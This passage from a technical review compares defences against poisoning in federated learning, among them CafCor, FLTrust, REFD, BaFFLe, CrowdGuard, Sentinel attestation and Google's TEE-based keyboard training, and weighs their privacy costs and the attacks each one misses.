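The server combines the updates with a new rule, CAF. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces each client's weight according to its update's squared distance from the mean along that direction. It repeats this until the total weight falls below $K - 2f$, then returns the weighted average from the step where the variation along the chosen direction was smallest. An exact calculation takes time proportional to $d^3$, which *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine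 Learning* describes as a bottleneck for large models. The tests of CafCor used an approximate version that takes time proportional to $fKd\log d$.

The privacy guarantee covers a client's whole dataset. It holds against an honest-but-curious server even if all the malicious clients tell the server their seeds. The server must know an upper limit on the number of attackers, which has to be below half, and the proof of accuracy assumes that gradients have a fixed maximum length. For large models with fairly similar client data, the main part of the error is of the order of

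$$\frac{(f+1)\,d}{K^2\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with $d/(K^2\varepsilon^2)$ for a trusted server and $d/(K\varepsilon^2)$ when each client adds independent noise. For twenty hospitals, one of them malicious, that is twice the error with a trusted server and a tenth of the error with independent noise. The advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows.

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with 100 clients that held similar data, 5 of which used the attack by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg described earlier. When no malicious client shared its seeds, the model was 83 per cent accurate on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on clothing images, the same as when trained with a trusted server and no attackers. When the malicious clients colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8 points on digits and hardly at all on clothing. Training with independent client noise reached about 30 per cent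 at best on digits, even without attackers.

But the privacy budgets in these tests were very large. With 5 attackers, $\varepsilon$ was 27.8 for digits and 39.6 for clothing. Even the smaller figure allows one client to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a trillion, so the formal guarantee gives no useful protection. Shared noise gave much better accuracy than independent noise at the same nominal budget, but the tests don't show that CafCor can train an accurate model with strong privacy.

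Another test used heterogeneous data, ten honest clients and up to five malicious ones, with a trusted server and record-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 13.7$. When attackers flipped labels, CAF kept accuracy on digits at about 90 per cent, while the trimmed mean and the two medians reached just above 50 per cent at best. This suggests that the choice of aggregation rule matters a great deal once there is noise, which is consistent with the theory.

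CafCor also needs both members of a pair to take part in the same round. If a phone loses its connection, the noise it shared with the others stays in the total, and the published algorithm has no step to remove it. Twenty hospitals that train together in every round could meet this condition much more easily than a million phones.

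## How update-only defence compares with defences that use more evidence

Update-only defence has four privacy advantages. Clients keep their own records, nobody has to gather a clean dataset (which would itself contain some people's records), no client inspects another client's model, and nobody needs special hardware. Most alternatives give up one of these advantages to get better evidence about what clients did.

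The main disadvantage of update-only defence is that the server nearly always has to read each client's update, which allows privacy attacks. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* and CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) warn of these attacks. Both are explainers in a series by NIST, the US government's standards institute, and the British government.

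### Whether an update is personal data

European data-protection law covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, so organisations need to know whether an update counts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined the question with Spain's data protection agency and warns organisations not to assume that updates are anonymous (EDPS, 2025). Whoever is legally responsible for the data has to decide case by case, when designing the system, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the clients exchange. If so, the system needs safeguards.

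The EDPS doesn't expect the answer to be yes in every case. It describes reconstruction as complicated and likely to succeed for only a fraction of the training data, which fits the experiments described earlier. It also considers sharing updates less risky than sharing whole datasets. Its paper is a technical briefing, expressly not a policy position, so it doesn't settle any particular case.

The same leak can matter more for a phone than for a hospital. If an update reveals only that a tenth of a hospital's scans show pneumonia, nobody can learn anything about a particular patient from it. A similar estimate from a phone describes its owner, because all the data come from one person. If the server can link the update to that person, rough label proportions may be enough to make the update personal data, even if nobody could reconstruct a single message.

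Keeping clients' data separate also makes its quality harder to check. The EDPS notes that nobody can compare one client's records with another's or examine the training data as a whole. It suggests testing whether a client's update improves the model's predictions, but the server needs some data for that test. Its suggestion that detecting outliers can usually mitigate data poisoning is too optimistic for clients as different as the twenty hospitals. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* is closer to the evidence in stating that there is often "no observable difference" between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data.

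### A small clean dataset at the server

FLTrust, the most accurate defence on heterogeneous data in the FLPoison benchmark, gives the server a reference point of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server's operator collect a small clean dataset, with 100 examples by default. They give the example of Google, which enlists employees to type on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each round has four steps:

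1. The server trains the current model on its own examples, just as a client would, and obtains an update $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and $\Delta_0$. Negative scores become zero.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In symbols,

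$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k, \qquad T_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

Suppose the server's own update is (2, 0) and three clients send (1, 0), (3, 4) and (−30, 0). Their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. The first two updates become (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) after rescaling, and the weighted average is (1.7, 0.6). The third client has no effect because its score is 0, however long its update is.

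Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on small photographs with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately heterogeneous data:

| Test | Averaging (%) | Coordinate-wise median (%) | FLTrust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with no attack | 16 | 25 | 18 |
| Error under an attack designed against the median and trimmed mean | 81 | 75 | 20 |
| Error under an attack designed against FLTrust | 90 | 82 | 20 |
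| Success rate of an enlarged backdoor | 100 | 96 | 2 |

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server compares clients' updates with its own instead of with one another. In a test where the honest clients held similar data, a digit classifier had a 4 per cent error rate even when 60 per cent of clients were malicious and used the attack designed against FLTrust. Averaging without an attack gave the same error rate. FLTrust still depended on the clients' updates. In a test where the digit data varied between clients, training on the server's 100 examples alone gave 21 per cent error, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust.

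Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's error stays bounded for any number of attackers, but only if the loss is bowl-shaped and all the data, including the server's, come from one distribution. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/n_0}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n_0$ the number of clean examples. For the digit-reading network and 100 examples, this factor is about 129, so the theorem guarantees very little.

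How well FLTrust works depends on which examples the server has. If its 100 chest scans include no case of the rare disease, its own update pushes the model away from that diagnosis. The referral centre's update pushes towards it, so the centre could get a trust score of zero. But if the server has correctly labelled scans of both the rare disease and ordinary pneumonia, it can begin to tell the referral centre from the client that mislabels pneumonia. The two-worlds argument no longer applies, because the server has information that the updates don't contain. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the server's examples don't differ too much from the clients' data overall.

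Clients reveal no more than under update-only defence, but the people whose records make up the clean dataset lose some privacy. The dataset also makes a curious server more dangerous, because it may supply the reference examples that property inference needs.

REFD uses clean data to test each client's predictions. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, designed it against attackers who have no real data and train on synthetic images instead. Such attacks tend to bias the model towards one class or make it unsure of everything. The server runs each client's model on a labelled reference set with equal numbers of every class and calculates two quantities. The balance $B$ is one divided by the standard deviation of the number of times the model predicts each class (or 1 if the deviation is zero). The confidence $V$ is the average probability that the model gives to its preferred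 class. With equal weights, the score is

$$\frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

and the server rejects a fixed number of clients with the lowest scores.

Suppose the reference set has ten images from each of ten classes. One model predicts five of the classes 12 times each and the others 8 times each, so the standard deviation of the class counts is 2 and $B$ is 0.5. With a confidence of 0.8, it scores 0.62. A model that assigns all 100 images to one class has a standard deviation of 30 and scores 0.06, even with a confidence of 0.9.

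How much confidence affects the score depends on the size of the reference set, which seems to be a flaw. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the standard deviations are 100 times larger, $B$ is tiny and the score is almost exactly $2B$, so confidence hardly matters. Huang and colleagues present results using 10,000 images, although they found no significant difference with 1,000.

When clients' data differed most, models trained with REFD to classify clothing images were more than 70 per cent accurate under both synthetic-data attacks. Bulyan, an update-only defence that combines Krum with a trimmed mean, reached about 40 per cent. REFD did worse than other defences against the Min-Max attack, and Huang and colleagues recommend combining it with those defences. REFD would probably also reject the honest clinic that treats a single diagnosis, since local training would bias the clinic's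 model towards that diagnosis. Because REFD rejects a fixed number of clients, it excludes honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

*Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that examines each model's internal responses. The server trains a reference model on public data, and a second model, the auditor, learns what the reference model's internal responses normally look like. The server then runs each client's model on public examples and rejects the client if the auditor classifies too many responses as abnormal. The limit depends on the auditor's results for the reference model. If the auditor classifies 5 per cent of that model's responses as abnormal on the examples used for training and 8 per cent on the others, the server allows a client up to $8 + (8 - 5) = 11$ per cent.

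Raza and colleagues assume that the public data represent every class and that attackers cannot poison them. They concede that this assumption may look very strong, but argue that public datasets are common in fields such as health. That may be true of heart rhythms, which they used in one of their tests, but a consortium studying a rare disease may have formed because no public dataset covers that disease.

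### Models tested on other clients' data

Clients collectively hold more varied labelled data than a server could gather. BaFFLe, which checks the combined model for backdoors, lets them use those data to vote on it:

1. After each round, the server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and, in the standard setting, the last 21 models it accepted.
2. Each client runs the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often each model misses that class and how often it predicts that class wrongly.
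3. The client compares the latest change in these errors with earlier changes, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier.
4. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

The method assumes that a new backdoor usually changes the model's errors on one or two classes in a way that people can detect without knowing the trigger.

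Malicious voters complicate the choice of threshold. Suppose two of the ten voters are malicious. If all eight honest voters judge correctly, any threshold from three to eight votes gives the right result. But honest voters may have too few relevant examples to judge well. If two of them misjudge, up to four votes could be wrong and only six are sure to be right, so the threshold has to be five or six. *BaFFLe* therefore treats a simple majority as unsafe when clients' data differ.

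With a threshold of five, the clients' vote caught every backdoor in the main tests on small photographs and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models. A server that ran the same check on its own data also caught every backdoor, but wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models. In a harder test, the attacker first made sure the poisoned model passed the check on the attacker's own data. The clients' vote missed 11 per cent of attacks in one of three settings, and the server alone missed a third of attacks in two of the settings. When the clients and the server both voted, they missed none.

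The length of the history also matters. The check missed every attack on a model of handwritten characters when it had only ten earlier changes to compare, but missed none when it had 20.

These attacks were conspicuous, however, because in each one a single client tried to replace the whole model in one round. In the attack on handwritten characters, the client also relabelled an entire class. A backdoor that grew slowly over many rounds would change the errors less from one model to the next, and the poisoned models might become part of the history that defines normal behaviour.

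BaFFLe has all four privacy advantages of update-only defence and also works with secure aggregation, so the server doesn't need to see individual updates. But its voters receive a long sequence of shared models, and the curious client described earlier recovered other people's sentences from the differences between successive models. A phone that takes part once would normally see just one version. The extra models also take time to send. For the digit-reading network, 22 models total about 146 megabytes per voter.

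A vote on the combined model can't show which client poisoned it. If the attacker is one phone among millions, the server discards one round of training and may never select that phone again. In a consortium where the same twenty hospitals take part every time, a single persistent attacker could get every round rejected and stop the training.

*CrowdGuard* (2022) has clients vote on individual models instead, so the server can exclude only the suspicious ones. The server sends every client's model to trusted execution environments (TEEs) on other clients' machines. Software in the TEEs compares how the models' hidden layers respond to the local data, and each client votes on each model. The TEEs should stop a hospital from running privacy attacks on another hospital's model. If the TEEs failed, each hospital could study the others' models, which can't happen when only the server receives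 them.

### Proof that the client ran the right program

An ordinary server can't confirm what code a client ran. Remote attestation is meant to solve this problem: secure hardware on the client's device signs a statement about the software, and the server checks the signature. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a system of this kind called Sentinel. (They are a different team from those behind FLPoison and FLDetector.) It works as follows:

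1. The operator adds recording points to the training program before distributing it.
2. In each round, the server sends every client the shared model and a new random number, called a challenge.
3. While the client trains, a recorder in its TEE notes which path the program takes and monitors important values. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset must not change. The weights may change only through the prescribed training step.
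4. The TEE signs the record, the update and the challenge together. The challenge prevents the client from reusing an old report.
5. The server checks the signature, compares the record with what normal training would produce, and includes the update only if everything matches.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds. The attackers either redirected the program to a malicious training step or replaced the honest update with a harmful one. Sentinel reduced the backdoors' success rate to zero in all eight tests. The rate reached as high as 49.5 per cent with FLTrust, compared with a maximum of 3 per cent in FLTrust's own paper, and as high as 99.9 per cent with Krum.

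Sentinel's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because both attacks interfere with the program while the recorder is running, which is what the recorder is designed to detect. Some of the comparison figures are also hard to believe. In the tests of untargeted attacks on small photographs, Krum's accuracy reached 88.5 per cent, while no other method exceeded 69 per cent.

Recording added modest overhead on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, increasing training time by about 9 to 20 per cent and memory use by less than 1 per cent. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds. The record roughly doubled in length when the number of training examples doubled, so its length might also help expose a client that exaggerates the size of its dataset.

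Attestation doesn't show that the data are true. Suppose a client relabels its pneumonia scans as the rare disease before training starts. The program loads the false labels, leaves them unchanged and trains on them as prescribed. The TEE signs an accurate record of normal training, and the server accepts the update. Sentinel would detect labels changed after loading, but it doesn't check them beforehand. Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against both data poisoning and model poisoning, but it defends against data poisoning only when the tampering happens during training.

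In effect, the signature proves that the client produced the update by running the agreed program on some dataset. FedREDefense is designed to infer roughly the same thing from the update alone. Neither defence stops an attacker who runs the program on false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes construct data that yield a chosen malicious update, so even perfect attestation wouldn't limit every attacker to crude mislabelling.

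Attestation still removes some of an attacker's best options. A client can't enlarge its update after training, and the server can rely on the program to limit how many examples each client uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such limits very effective against data poisoning. Attestation is also fair to unusual clients. The referral centre passes because it ran the right program, even if its patients are very different from those of other clients.

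Clients lose little privacy if they already have suitable hardware. Their data stays on their devices, though the server receives a detailed record of the training run as well as each update. Every client's TEE has to work as intended, and Zhang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the device, such as interference with its sensors.

### Google's system for phone keyboards

Google moved the training itself into TEEs in its data centres. Daly and colleagues announced the system on 2 October 2026, and it now trains models for Gboard. Phones send no updates:

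1. A public log lists the training program and an access policy that names the exact software allowed to read the data.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data with a key tied to that policy, and uploads the result.
3. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption key only to TEEs that prove they are running the permitted software.
4. Those TEEs train the model. The published program has to add enough noise for differential privacy before it releases anything to Google.

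The key service also prevents Google from rerunning a round to get a second result with different noise, because averaging the two results would cancel some of the noise. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from the state it saved at round 200 or later, but not from round 150.

The system lacks the first advantage of update-only defence because the records leave the phones, although only in encrypted form. It counts as federated learning under a definition the same group proposed in 2024, which emphasises clients' control over their data rather than where the computation happens.

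The privacy evidence is unusually good for this field. Daly and colleagues measure the guarantee with zCDP, a form of differential privacy in which, as with $\varepsilon$, a smaller number means more privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a new English model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. People typed equally fast with both and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often. With $\delta$ at one in a billion, the usual conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 for the new model and 7.9 for the old one. The "3x smaller" budget therefore cuts $\varepsilon$ by less than half. That is a real improvement, but an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 is still not small.

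Most of the gain came from better scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were idle, so one phone could contribute to as many as 8 of the first 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions. Because the uploads were already collected, the new program could limit each phone to 3 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. It takes less noise to hide a phone that contributes less often. To reach a zCDP of 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16.

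The new system also reaches more people. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The old system was more likely to select phones that were often available or available at unpopular times.

But the guarantee depends on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations, including side channels, through which an observer can learn secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. NIST adds that anyone relying on a TEE has to trust the processor's manufacturer. A failure would also be more serious than in the old system, because an attacker who broke the protection could read training data directly instead of reconstructing it from updates.

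The system also has smaller limits. Google can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not what they contain. The key service enforces the expiry of decryption keys only on a best-effort basis. Because Google writes the training program, the public log protects people only if independent experts read it. So far, the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

Daly and colleagues don't describe any defence against poisoning. They mention model poisoning only when discussing OpenFL, an Intel system that uses TEEs on the clients so that the server can check what code each client ran before accepting its update. Google's design stops phones from submitting invented gradients, because the phones no longer compute gradients. A malicious phone can still upload false training data, which the TEEs would process like any other data. Differential privacy limits the effect of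 one phone, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of malicious phones grows.

In principle, the published program could examine the data or run any of the filters described earlier without showing Google the results for individual phones. A rule that inspected the examples would have far more evidence than an update provides. But attackers could read the rule because the program is public, and the rule would still need a way to detect false labels.

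### The approaches compared

The table includes RoFL, the cryptographic system that proves an update is short, because it reveals less to the server than any other approach that checks individual clients. The last column lists attacks that can succeed even when each system works as designed.

| Approach | Evidence used | Who sees what | Trust required | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update-only defence | Updates, sometimes from many rounds | The server reads each update | The server; usually an honest majority of clients | Updates that resemble honest ones; backdoors on rare inputs |
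| Proof of length (RoFL) | Proof that each hidden update is within a limit | The server sees the sum and who passed, and possibly each update's length | The cryptography; a server that performs the checks correctly | Harmful updates within the limit |
| Clean data at the server (FLTrust, REFD) | Updates or models, tested against clean examples | The server reads each update and the clean examples | The server; clean examples that are correct and representative | Backdoors that the clean examples don't reveal; for REFD, often Min-Max |
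| Votes on the combined model (BaFFLe) | The model's errors on other clients' data | Voters see recent shared models; the server can see only sums and votes | Enough honest voters with suitable data | Backdoors that barely change the voters' errors |
| Votes on individual models (CrowdGuard) | Hidden-layer responses to other clients' data | The server collects each model; TEEs on other clients examine it | The clients' TEEs; enough honest voters | Probably backdoors that leave no trace on the voters' data |
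| Attestation (Sentinel) | A signed record of each training run | The server reads each update and the record | The server; every client's TEE and recording software | Correct training on false data |
| Training in server TEEs (Google) | No published check on clients' honesty | TEEs process the records; Google sees noisy results and which uploads each round uses | The TEEs and their manufacturers; outside experts who read the program | False training data, apart from the limit that differential privacy sets |
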